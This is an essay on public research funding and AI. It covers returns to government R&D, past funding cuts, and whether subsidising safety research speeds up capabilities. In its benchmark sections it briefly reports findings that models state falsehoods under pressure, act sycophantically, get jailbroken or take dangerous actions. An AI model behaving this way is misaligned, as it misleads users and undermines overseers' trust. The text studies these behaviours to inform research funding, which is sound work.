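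Public research raises productivity slowly. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023; last revised December 2025) identifies every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies. It finds that increases in non-defence research led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher productivity, and it estimates a return of 140% to 210%. If that is right, cutting public science to slow AI would take a long time to work and would sacrifice large economic gains.

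### More spending is not always more research

These results seem to contradict the idea that researchers' pay absorbs much of a subsidy. Part of the explanation is what the studies compare. A British firm just below the size limit might hire an engineer away from a firm just above it. The comparison would then make the tax relief look effective, even though the country had no more engineers than before.

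Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used survey data on American scientists and engineers to measure the effect on pay directly. He found that federal research spending raised their pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account, adds that mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such gain, which makes it less likely that a generally strong economy caused the increases. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a reported 10% increase in research would really be about 7%. Companies without federal money also had to pay more for researchers, so some of the public research displaced theirs.

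At least about two thirds of the measured effect remains after Goolsbee's correction. His study is old, and Bloom and colleagues note that economy-wide studies disagree about the amount of crowding out. Goolsbee's finding matters most for a field such as AI, where many rich companies want to hire the same few people.

Large firms may even hire researchers to keep them away from competitors. In Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' model, an established company bids up researchers' pay so that newcomers can't afford them. A tax on established companies then speeds up innovation by freeing researchers to work for newcomers. Taxing frontier labs could speed up AI research in the same way, but only if newcomers were better at research than the labs they challenge. This seems unlikely in frontier AI, where a newcomer also needs billions of dollars' worth of chips.

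Bloom and colleagues expect tax credits and direct funding to work best in the short run, and measures that increase the number of scientists to work better in the long run. They draw on Romer's argument, in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001), that more research requires more people able to do it. A government could therefore slow research by admitting fewer foreign researchers. The strict American immigration quotas of the 1920s reduced invention, according to studies that Bloom and colleagues cite. Limiting immigration would also deprive safety research of people, and many of the researchers kept out could work on AI in another country.

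### What it costs to change a researcher's subject

A government that can't easily change the amount of research may still be able to change its direction. If researchers are scarce, a subsidy for one kind of work draws them away from another. This helps if the goal is more safety research and less capabilities research, but it only works if researchers are willing to switch.

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how willing medical scientists are to change their research subject for funding. The NIH sometimes sets aside money, typically $2 million to $3 million, for research on a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared the subject of each call for proposals with the earlier publications of scientists who might apply. Scientists responded to money, but similarity to their existing work mattered much more. According to the American Economic Association's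 *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was most similar to the subject had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of similarity.

*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million in funding to accept a 30% change in subject, more than any of the funding agency's common grants provides. Scientists who won grants targeted at a chosen subject published more and moved their work closer to that subject, but both effects faded within four to five years. Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

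Moving 1,000 researchers by that amount, at $4 million each, would cost $4 billion, nearly the whole federal AI research budget for 2025. AI researchers may be cheaper to move. A biologist has spent years learning to work with particular organisms and equipment, while someone who trains language models can use much of the same knowledge and software to test them or study what goes on inside them. But a frontier lab pays far more than a university, so a grant that covers the cost of changing subject but not the lost salary won't persuade many people to leave.

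A grant can also be less effective if the funder specifies its subject too narrowly. The US Air Force used to ask small companies to solve tightly specified problems, such as replacing the silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought it needed. In a comparison described in Howell's review, winning an open competition made a company more likely to sell its technology to the military, attract venture capital and obtain patents, while winning a specified one had no measurable effect on any of these. Open competitions attracted different companies, but they had larger effects even among firms that entered both kinds. An agency that funds AI safety might do better to describe a broad problem, such as detecting deception by models, and let researchers propose how to solve it.

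A funder also can't control which fields benefit from the research. Half of the patents that Azoulay and colleagues traced to NIH grants were for a different disease than the grant was. Safety research could similarly advance AI capabilities.

### Grants, tax credits, prizes and purchase commitments

| Form of subsidy | What it rewards | Who pays if the research fails | Can it steer research? |
|---|---|---|---|
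| Grant | A promising proposal | Mostly the government | Yes, down to a single project |
| Tax credit | Spending on research | The company and the government | Hardly, since the company chooses the subject |
| Prize | A result that passes a set test | The researcher | Yes, towards a goal that judges can measure |
| Purchase commitment | A product that meets a set standard | The company | Yes, towards a usable product |

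Tax credits mainly change the amount of research, more than the kind. Bloom and colleagues see this as a drawback, because grants can favour work with large spillovers, such as basic research at universities. They are more critical of patent boxes, which tax income from patents at a lower rate. Patent boxes mostly change where companies report their profits, and a study of several European countries found no effect on actual invention.

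With a prize, the government doesn't have to choose who is most likely to succeed. In 2004 the military research agency DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest across a desert course. No vehicle finished, so DARPA doubled the prize the next year, and five vehicles completed the course. It is much harder to test whether an AI system is safe than to see whether a vehicle has crossed a finish line, because developers can train a system to pass the test without making it safer in general. A prize also pays only at the end, so a university team needs another source of money for compute until then.

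A purchase commitment goes further and guarantees a market. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to buy vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers would get the money only if their vaccines met a standard and those countries wanted them. A government could similarly promise to buy software that monitors AI agents or chips that are harder to steal data from. It could also require safety features in the AI systems it buys for its own use. But if it pays more for safe systems that are also more capable, companies have a reason to improve both safety and capabilities.

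## What happened when governments stopped funding a field?

When a government stops funding a field, the field usually falls behind for a few years and recovers once other funders step in. American research on embryonic stem cells followed this pattern after 2001. AI research took about a decade to recover from the cuts of the 1970s, when it had few other sources of money. Companies now pay for nearly all frontier AI research, so ending grants would mainly hurt universities, where some of the safety research takes place.

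### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, which makes them useful for studying diseases and perhaps for treating them. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Their method destroyed embryos, and US law barred federal funding for such research, so Thomson used money from a biotechnology company.

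In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could pay for research on embryonic cell lines that already existed, but not for creating new lines or studying them. (A cell line is a population of cells grown from a single source.) Companies, states and charities could still fund work on new lines, but scientists who also took federal grants had to do that work in a separate laboratory. Scientists mostly lost money they had expected rather than money they already had, because the NIH had invited applications in 2000 but hadn't yet awarded any grants.

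Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared human embryonic stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that scientists discovered at about the same time and that Bush's policy didn't affect. They counted the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. Suppose American papers building on the stem cell discoveries double while foreign ones quadruple, and in RNA interference both triple. Since American and foreign papers grow equally in RNA interference, we would expect American stem cell papers to quadruple too. They have grown, but to only half the expected number, a shortfall of 50%.

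The measured shortfall was 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. Researchers must have started most of the work published in 2001 before Bush's announcement. Furman and colleagues think that uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged scientists, so a government might slow a field just by leaving its funding in doubt.

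The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only in part. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. The funding gap was small enough for donors to fill. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, and private funders apparently spent a similar amount. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments helped later, and New Jersey paid out the first state research grants in December 2005.

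Raising private money still took time. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his work in the field because of the effort fundraising required.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) were more sceptical in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. The table gives each group's share of the world's papers from 1999 to 2010 (from 1998 for RNA interference).

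| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag, so the disagreement is mainly about its size. Scientists worldwide published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so paper counts are weak evidence about the period when the lag was worst. Furman and colleagues had many more citations to analyze, but they compared the United States with other countries. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews indicating that people in China, India and Brazil saw American reluctance as an opportunity. If the policy sped up research abroad, part of the American shortfall reflects foreign gains, and the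 percentages overstate how much research the world lost.

The countries with restrictive rules, including Germany, Italy and Japan, typically banned some or all of this research. Their share of it was less than half their share of the other two fields. Legal limits therefore seem to have held back research much more than Bush's refusal to fund it, although public disapproval in those countries may also have discouraged scientists.

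Restrictions can also encourage scientists to find a less objectionable substitute. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka, working in Japan, turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells, and a year later he did the same with human cells. It is hard to know how much the restrictions contributed, but they gave scientists a good reason to look for a method like his, which needs no embryos. President Obama lifted Bush's limits in 2009.

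### Dangerous virus experiments

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, for instance by making bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Supporters want to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, while critics fear that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air.

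Officials tried to keep the funding pause narrow. Under HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), scientists could still test natural viruses, study isolated genes and run computer models. Affected work under existing contracts had to stop, while scientists with existing grants were supposed to pause voluntarily. The pause applied to every federal agency, so scientists couldn't move a blocked project from one agency to another, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. An agency head could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

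Scientists nevertheless complained within days that the pause had stopped protective work. In KBIA's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014), flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry said her stop-work order covered projects that included monitoring circulating flu viruses. Kanta Subbarao wanted to adapt the MERS virus to make mice ill, because scientists had no small animal on which to test treatments. The pause forbade this because it meant making the virus more harmful to a mammal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka warned that repeated pauses would delay better vaccines and antiviral drugs.

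The government's guidance the next month made clear that flu monitoring should continue unless it involved making viruses more dangerous. Schultz-Cherry's problem therefore came from a mistake in applying the rule, and officials could correct it. Subbarao's experiment did fall under the rule, so it could go ahead only with an exemption.

Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause eventually affected 21 projects, 10 of which received exemptions. Five of the exempted projects concerned flu and five MERS, according to TheBlaze (2017). Twenty-one projects are too few for a statistical comparison like the one for stem cells, and most of the evidence about the damage comes from the scientists whose work had stopped. Some of the damage may not appear in a count of projects. One bird flu researcher told his wife that it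 might be time to leave academic research, NZ Herald reports.

Officials had planned a 12-month review, but the pause lasted 38 months. When it ended in December 2017, the government began to review each risky proposal before funding it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had supported the pause, called this "a small step forward". He also wanted the restrictions to cover privately funded experiments, which the pause had not covered. But American funding gave the government some influence abroad, so Ron Fouchier had to put approved bird flu studies on hold in the Netherlands.

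Scientists disagree about whether the experiments count as safety research. Lipsitch thought they had "done almost nothing" to prepare the world for a pandemic. Others told NZ Herald that such studies had shown them which mutations to look for in the bird flu now killing wild birds. Even if Lipsitch is right, it would be hard to stop only the dangerous work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined about 7,000 papers on gain-of-function research and its opposite, loss-of-function research, which removes or weakens an organism's abilities. Scientists use the same procedures for both, so rules aimed at one would affect the other. AI safety researchers have a similar problem when they build a model that deceives people to study how to detect deception.

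On 5 May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy. The order came one day before a new oversight policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It covers infectious agents and toxins in general, whereas the 2014 pause named only three kinds of virus, so it is more likely to halt protective work too. It also called for a strategy to govern research that receives no federal money, the gap that had worried Lipsitch.

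### AI research in the 1970s

In the early 1970s universities did most AI research, and governments paid for much of it. Britain's main funder of university science, the Science Research Council, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field, and he charged for 39 days of work. McCarthy notes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding which applications to fund and that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI.

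Lighthill's report, published in 1973, divided AI into three kinds of work. He approved of automation for practical tasks and of using computers to study the brain, but he thought researchers had achieved little in the area between them, which was building robots and general-purpose programs. One reason was that the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively with the size of the problem, which quickly cancels the benefit of a faster computer. He was therefore recommending something like a selective cut to the work closest to general intelligence.

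British AI research slowed dramatically, and many historians hold Lighthill's report partly responsible. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council had steered Lighthill beforehand, so the report may have expressed doubts that the council already had. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI to flourish at Edinburgh, one of the two main British centres, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. A review for the council that year recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the centre was short of both.

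Some researchers left. Geoffrey Hinton, who had earned his doctorate at Edinburgh, struggled to find funding in Britain and moved to the United States in the late 1970s. He later became a leading figure in developing neural networks, the technology behind today's frontier models.

American funding also became harder to get. From 1969 Congress pressed the Department of Defense to pay only for research with a clear military purpose, and DARPA began to demand practical results. Its five-year speech-understanding programme ended in 1976 without the follow-up researchers had hoped for. The money returned in the 1980s, largely because Japan had announced an ambitious computing programme in 1981. Britain and the United States both responded with large programmes in 1983, after about ten years of restraint.

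These cuts are weak evidence of what would happen to safety research, because hardly any existed at the time. The officials who made them doubted that AI worked and weren't afraid of it. Few companies were ready to replace the lost money then, whereas today's AI companies have working products and paying customers.

### How university researchers adapt to lost grants

When DARPA cut its funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004, it cited higher corporate spending on university research as one reason. Babina, He and colleagues use this decision to introduce *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, a study of the effects of funding cuts. They followed about 18,000 people at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, using records of who was paid from which grant. They compared people in narrow fields where federal funding temporarily fell by at least 40% with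 colleagues whose fields had no such cut.

Researchers in the affected fields published about 15% less, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more influential than average. A researcher's chance of starting a high-tech company fell by about 80% of its average level, with the strongest effect among graduate students and recent PhDs. But the chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled. The additional patents tended to be less cited and narrower in application, and more of them belonged to companies.

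Private money explains much of this pattern. Researchers' total funding fell by 14%, less than their federal funding did. In fields that received any private money, private funding rose by 29%. A federal grant normally leaves researchers free to publish their results or start a company with them, whereas a corporate sponsor usually claims rights to what they discover. More than 40% of company-owned patents came from research that the same company had funded.

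If computer scientists react the same way, a cut in grants will push some of them towards work that companies want. For AI, this probably means more capabilities research and less published safety research, which would defeat the purpose of the cut. A corporate sponsor might pay for safety work that its own products need, but it has less reason to fund a study that could embarrass it. However, most of the evidence comes from other fields. Babina and colleagues counted publications in PubMed, a database of medical and biological research, and AI researchers publish much of their work elsewhere.

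### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

When the NSF began cancelling grants in April 2025, it announced that it would no longer support research to combat misinformation if the results could be used to restrict free speech. The cancelled grants included deepfake detection projects, so the policy also affected AI safety research.

The proposed budget cuts were much larger. The administration asked Congress to cut federal research funding by 22% in one year and basic research by 34%, according to *Federal Research Cuts Threaten U.S. Innovation and Leadership* by the AAU, which represents leading research universities and campaigns against the cuts. For AI research, the 2026 request was 42% below the 2025 estimate at the NSF and 41% below it at the NIH. Both cuts were just above the threshold that Babina and colleagues used for a large shock. Congress rejected most of the planned cut to the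 NSF's overall budget.

If Congress accepted such cuts in a later year, the effects could be worse than those Babina and colleagues measured. The researchers they studied lost money in one narrow field and could apply for grants in a neighbouring one. If every field shrank at once, researchers could not move to one whose funding was intact. In the study, researchers without a recent grant suffered most, and that group would presumably include many young academics entering AI safety.

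Funding cuts would hurt some parts of AI more than others. Batalis finds in *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters* that the NIH and NSF play a major role in American work combining AI with biology, and warns that China could take the lead if that support fades. Federal budgets don't separate AI safety from other AI research, so they can't show how much safety work the government has stopped funding or might stop funding. Ithaka S+R's *Federal Funding Cuts and Research Universities* describes a tracker of the cuts' effects on the research workforce, which may provide better evidence.

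### When companies pay for the research

American universities get about 55% of their research money from the federal government, according to HeraldNet's *Public colleges have most to lose in federal funding cuts*. The federal share of all AI research spending is far smaller. If we assume that companies spend $100 billion a year on AI research, the federal AI budget of $4.2 billion pays for about 4% of the total. Ending that budget would then slow capabilities research by roughly 4%, and probably less, because much of the money goes to medicine and other applications.

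Suppose that federal grants also pay for a fifth of safety research. Without them, capabilities research would continue at 96% of its former pace and safety research at 80%. The safety work completed before AI reached a dangerous level would fall to 0.80/0.96, or 83%, of what it would have been with the grants. The share may not be a fifth, but ending the grants would reduce the total safety work completed by then if the share is anything above 4%. A government could avoid this loss by cutting only capabilities grants, but that would still barely slow the labs.

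The stem cell case suggests that even this small slowdown would be temporary. The universities that recovered best could raise money elsewhere, and a frontier lab can raise much more than Harvard could. Some academics who lost their grants would also take jobs at the labs, which are short of skilled researchers, so the cut might speed up the labs' work.

Cuts to government funding could matter more over a decade or two, once they reduced the supply of trained researchers and new ideas. To cause a sudden drop in AI funding like that of the 1970s, a government would have to get investors and customers to spend less, since they now fund the field as research councils did then.

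## Can safety research be subsidised without speeding up capabilities?

Ending research grants would barely slow the frontier labs, so a government that wants more safety work relative to capabilities work might do better to pay for safety research directly. But some of this research also makes AI models more capable or easier to sell. In most cases these side effects are probably too small to cancel the benefit, but they vary a lot by subject and nobody measures them well.

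### Why companies do too little safety research

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that knowledge spillovers discourage companies from doing AI safety research in particular. Such research produces ideas and algorithms, which spread more easily than machines or buildings. Its costs come at the start, before anyone knows whether an approach works. Several of its main subjects are so new that much of the work is still exploratory. For example, Trout dates serious research on the circuits inside neural networks to about 2020.

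Labs pay for safety work that improves their products. A bank doesn't want a chatbot that invents facts, so a lab that solved this problem would win customers. But making a rare catastrophe slightly less likely does little for a lab's sales next quarter. Trout cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer people chose "much more" over "more" when the question's examples of safety research included biased decisions. He infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, but the wording of one question is weak evidence for that. He also notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems.

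Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't pay for his study. He wants the law to make labs carry insurance against catastrophes. A single insurer that covered all the labs would keep most of the benefit of any safety research it funded. But he accepts that insurers wouldn't fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products, and he considers public grants essential.

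Labs will mostly do research that makes their products more reliable anyway, so subsidising it adds little. This is also the safety research most likely to make models more useful. Research on rare disasters attracts less private money and does less for sales. A funder who avoids paying for work the labs would do themselves will therefore also avoid many of the capability spillovers.

### The safety-capabilities ratio

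*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) asks safety researchers to report how much a new method improves a measure of safety and how much it improves general abilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. It argues that research should improve the safety-capabilities ratio, which means making AI safer than it would have become through capabilities progress alone.

Each kind of research can help the other. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data before it learns a particular task, makes models more accurate and also more robust. An agent that understands its surroundings better can do more and is less likely to cause damage by accident. In the other direction, researchers who try to make models more truthful may simply make them more accurate, which is a gain in capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on honesty and calibration instead.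 (A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure.)

Research can sometimes improve safety without advancing capabilities much. More accurate image-recognition models tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar images, but researchers have found ways to improve this skill without raising accuracy much. Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities to study the problems of future models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many useful problems can be studied without doing this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the stronger models.

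The acceptable size of the spillover depends on how fast capabilities and safety are already advancing. In the first section's example, researchers completed 2 units of safety work in the two years before AI became dangerous. The table shows what happens if a subsidy adds half a unit of safety work a year.

| Capabilities gained per extra unit of safety work | Capabilities per year | Years until the danger level | Safety work done by then |
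|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The subsidy increases the total amount of safety work as long as each extra unit of safety research adds fewer than 2 units of capabilities research. That limit is the current pace of capabilities research divided by the current pace of safety research. Capabilities research is a much larger field, so the limit is probably high in reality. But any spillover into capabilities still brings the danger closer.

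### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also helped capabilities. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. This lets developers teach a goal that they can't easily write down, such as being helpful without being rude. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and it helped turn a program that continued people's text into an assistant that answers their questions.

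Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF, worked on it from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stands by that decision. He thinks the simplest plausible alignment strategies rely on human judgement, although he doesn't count every improvement to RLHF as progress in alignment. He also considered RLHF's commercial importance small, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well.

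A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and gave RLHF most of the credit. Another participant in the discussion thought the team behind ChatGPT would have used RLHF, or something equally good, without help from safety researchers.

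Critics replied that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it did little to improve safety, just as they did little to speed up capabilities. They are right that the argument applies to both effects. If a grant brings a method forward by a year, its safety and commercial benefits both arrive a year sooner, and the funder has to decide which matters more.

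The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* criticises much alignment research for solving the problem of "building a product that people will pay for". Where this criticism is right, the labs have good reason to pay for the research themselves.

### Safety tests that measure capability

A funder can't use the safety-capabilities ratio without good measures of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capabilities score for each model. It then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks (standard tests). A correlation of 100% means both measures rank the models in the same order, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. The tests of general ability had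 an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Safety benchmark | What a model needs to do | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognize what people consider right or wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally when deciding on loans or transplants | 33.2% |
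| Human Jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid merely repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied mostly reflected general capability. A lab can score higher on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. They warn that researchers applying for grants have a similar incentive.

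The correlation with accuracy can also depend on the formula used to measure calibration. The Brier score, a popular choice, had a 95.5% correlation because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A formula that measures only calibration error had a 20.1% correlation.

A high correlation suggests that a problem will shrink as models improve, so public money may achieve more elsewhere. Problems with negative correlations are more likely to persist or get worse. A high correlation doesn't prove, however, that work on a problem speeds up capabilities.

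Newer tests also suggest that more capable models aren't automatically safer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models, when pressured, state things they have reason to believe are false. Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general ability.

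Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that such results can depend heavily on the metric and the models chosen. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model whether the record of an AI agent's actions shows anything unsafe. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a 71% correlation with their scores on a general knowledge test. For accuracy on safe records alone, the correlation was only 16%, although it had been 85% among the first nine models tested. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. A funder who relied on one metric or a handful of models could easily reject a project that deserved support.

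### Could safety research make AI more dangerous?

Some critics think safety research can increase total risk even if it teaches nobody how to build a more capable model. A safeguard that reassures customers, investors and governments lets a developer release its model sooner and more widely. If a safeguard halves each user company's yearly chance of a serious accident, but three times as many companies then use the model, the expected number of accidents rises by half. Critics also worry that researchers will fix the failures they can see and leave the ones nobody understands.

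Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the danger of a false sense of security. They argued that many companies had no credible safety effort, but urged researchers to watch for it in future. That argument is now weaker for the largest labs, which have safety teams.

Another reply compares the number of people in each field. If ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would enlarge that workforce by only 10%. Their accidental contributions to capabilities should be smaller still, while ending their work would stop safety research. This is a good reason to expect small spillovers on average, though RLHF suggests that a single idea can matter far more than the number of people behind it. The comparison also doesn't address the worry about wider use.

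That worry is most serious for research that removes an obstacle to sales. For example, Trout notes that unreliable models have been slow to enter core financial work. Research that reveals dangers can have the opposite effect, because a bad test result gives a company or regulator a reason to delay a release.

Safeguards can also change which lab leads. If a safeguard is expensive and optional, a cautious lab may adopt it, slow down and fall behind a reckless lab that ignores it. Research that makes safeguards cheaper reduces this disadvantage, and a legal requirement to use them would remove most of it.

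### If safety compute is a fifth as useful for capabilities

Few people have estimated how much safety research advances capabilities. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, assumes a figure in order to model a slowdown. In its example, labs use 25% of their compute for safety research, 5% for capabilities research and the rest to serve customers. It assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute for capabilities research would. Each unit of compute used for safety research therefore advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit used for capabilities research.

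If a subsidy or rule moves compute to safety research, the effect on capabilities depends on where the compute comes from.

| Previous use of the 100 units | Capabilities work lost | Capabilities work gained through spillovers | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| Capabilities research | 100 | 20 | −80 |
| Half customers, half capabilities research | 50 | 20 | −30 |

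Suppose 100 units of compute spent on safety research advance capabilities as much as 20 units spent on capabilities research. A grant that buys those 100 units slows capabilities if more than 20 of them would otherwise have gone to capabilities research. When chips are scarce, a university that buys compute with a grant has to outbid other buyers. If 30 units would otherwise have gone to capabilities research and 70 to customers, the grant reduces capabilities work by a net 10 units. If all 100 would have gone to customers, or if the grant leads to the production of 100 extra units, it adds the equivalent of 20 units.

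Even an increase of 20 may be a good trade. Imagine a lab that uses 1,000 units of compute for capabilities research and 50 for safety research. With spillovers from the safety research, capabilities advance as if the lab had used 1,010 units on them. If the lab moves another 100 units from serving customers to safety research, that figure rises to 1,030, or 2% more, and its safety compute triples. If progress is proportional to compute, a danger that was two years away arrives about two weeks sooner. Tripling the compute probably won't triple the useful safety work, since researchers also need time and ideas, but the gain would have to be very small to make this a bad trade.

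Spillovers matter more when capabilities research is tightly limited. In the AI Futures Project's example, half of the capabilities progress that still comes from compute is a by-product of safety research.

The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the true fraction probably differs between subjects. If it were a half, moving 100 units from customers to safety research would add 50 units of capabilities work, while moving them from capabilities research would remove 50.

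### What governments pay for now

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. The fund began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some researchers also receive compute. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public funder, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to develop mathematical guarantees of how AI systems will behave.

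In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. The US National Science Foundation launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, a programme of about $20 million that it ran with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

These programmes are too small for their spillovers to have much effect on the pace of capabilities research, unless one of the funded projects produces a technique that advances capabilities as much as RLHF did. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spend more on capital projects in half an hour than the Alignment Project's entire budget.

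The Alignment Project chooses what to fund mainly by subject. Its research agenda covers interpretability and monitoring AI systems, along with more theoretical fields such as game theory and computational complexity. The NSF programme's call for proposals had an explicit rule against spillovers, which excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

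### Conditions, publication and choice of topic

The NSF's rule requires reviewers to predict what research will do before it begins. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability, so reviewers may often guess wrong. A funder could also withhold the last instalment of a grant until grantees have tested their method on a fixed model and reported the change in both safety and general ability. Ren and colleagues observe that researchers tend to abandon such norms once a benchmark becomes popular, but a grant contract can enforce them. This check would come too late to prevent a spillover from the funded project, but it would help the funder choose the next one.

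Mandatory publication could discourage labs from using subsidised compute for capabilities research, since their rivals would also get the results. The AI Futures Project prefers this to having officials classify each project, because it expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. It proposes the rule as part of a requirement that labs devote a minimum share of their compute to safety, which a later section covers, but a government could attach the same condition to a subsidy.

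A lab might keep its newest code and algorithms out of any experiment it had to publish, which would make the safety research less informative about the models that matter most. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, while making sure that the lab still publishes any capabilities progress. Alternatively, it suggests that auditors check whether the work is really safety research and estimate how much the lab would gain from any capabilities insights.

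Requiring publication is much less effective at screening out capabilities research at universities. Academics want to publish anyway, so the requirement gives them no reason to avoid such research, and it shares any findings that help capabilities with labs in every country. Universities may instead need a rule that lets grantees withhold results that mainly help capabilities.

Screening projects by topic is the cheapest method, because a funder can do it before spending anything. The benchmark results support funding work on sycophancy, honesty under pressure, resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and ways to remove or block dangerous knowledge. Models don't seem to improve in these areas just by becoming more capable.

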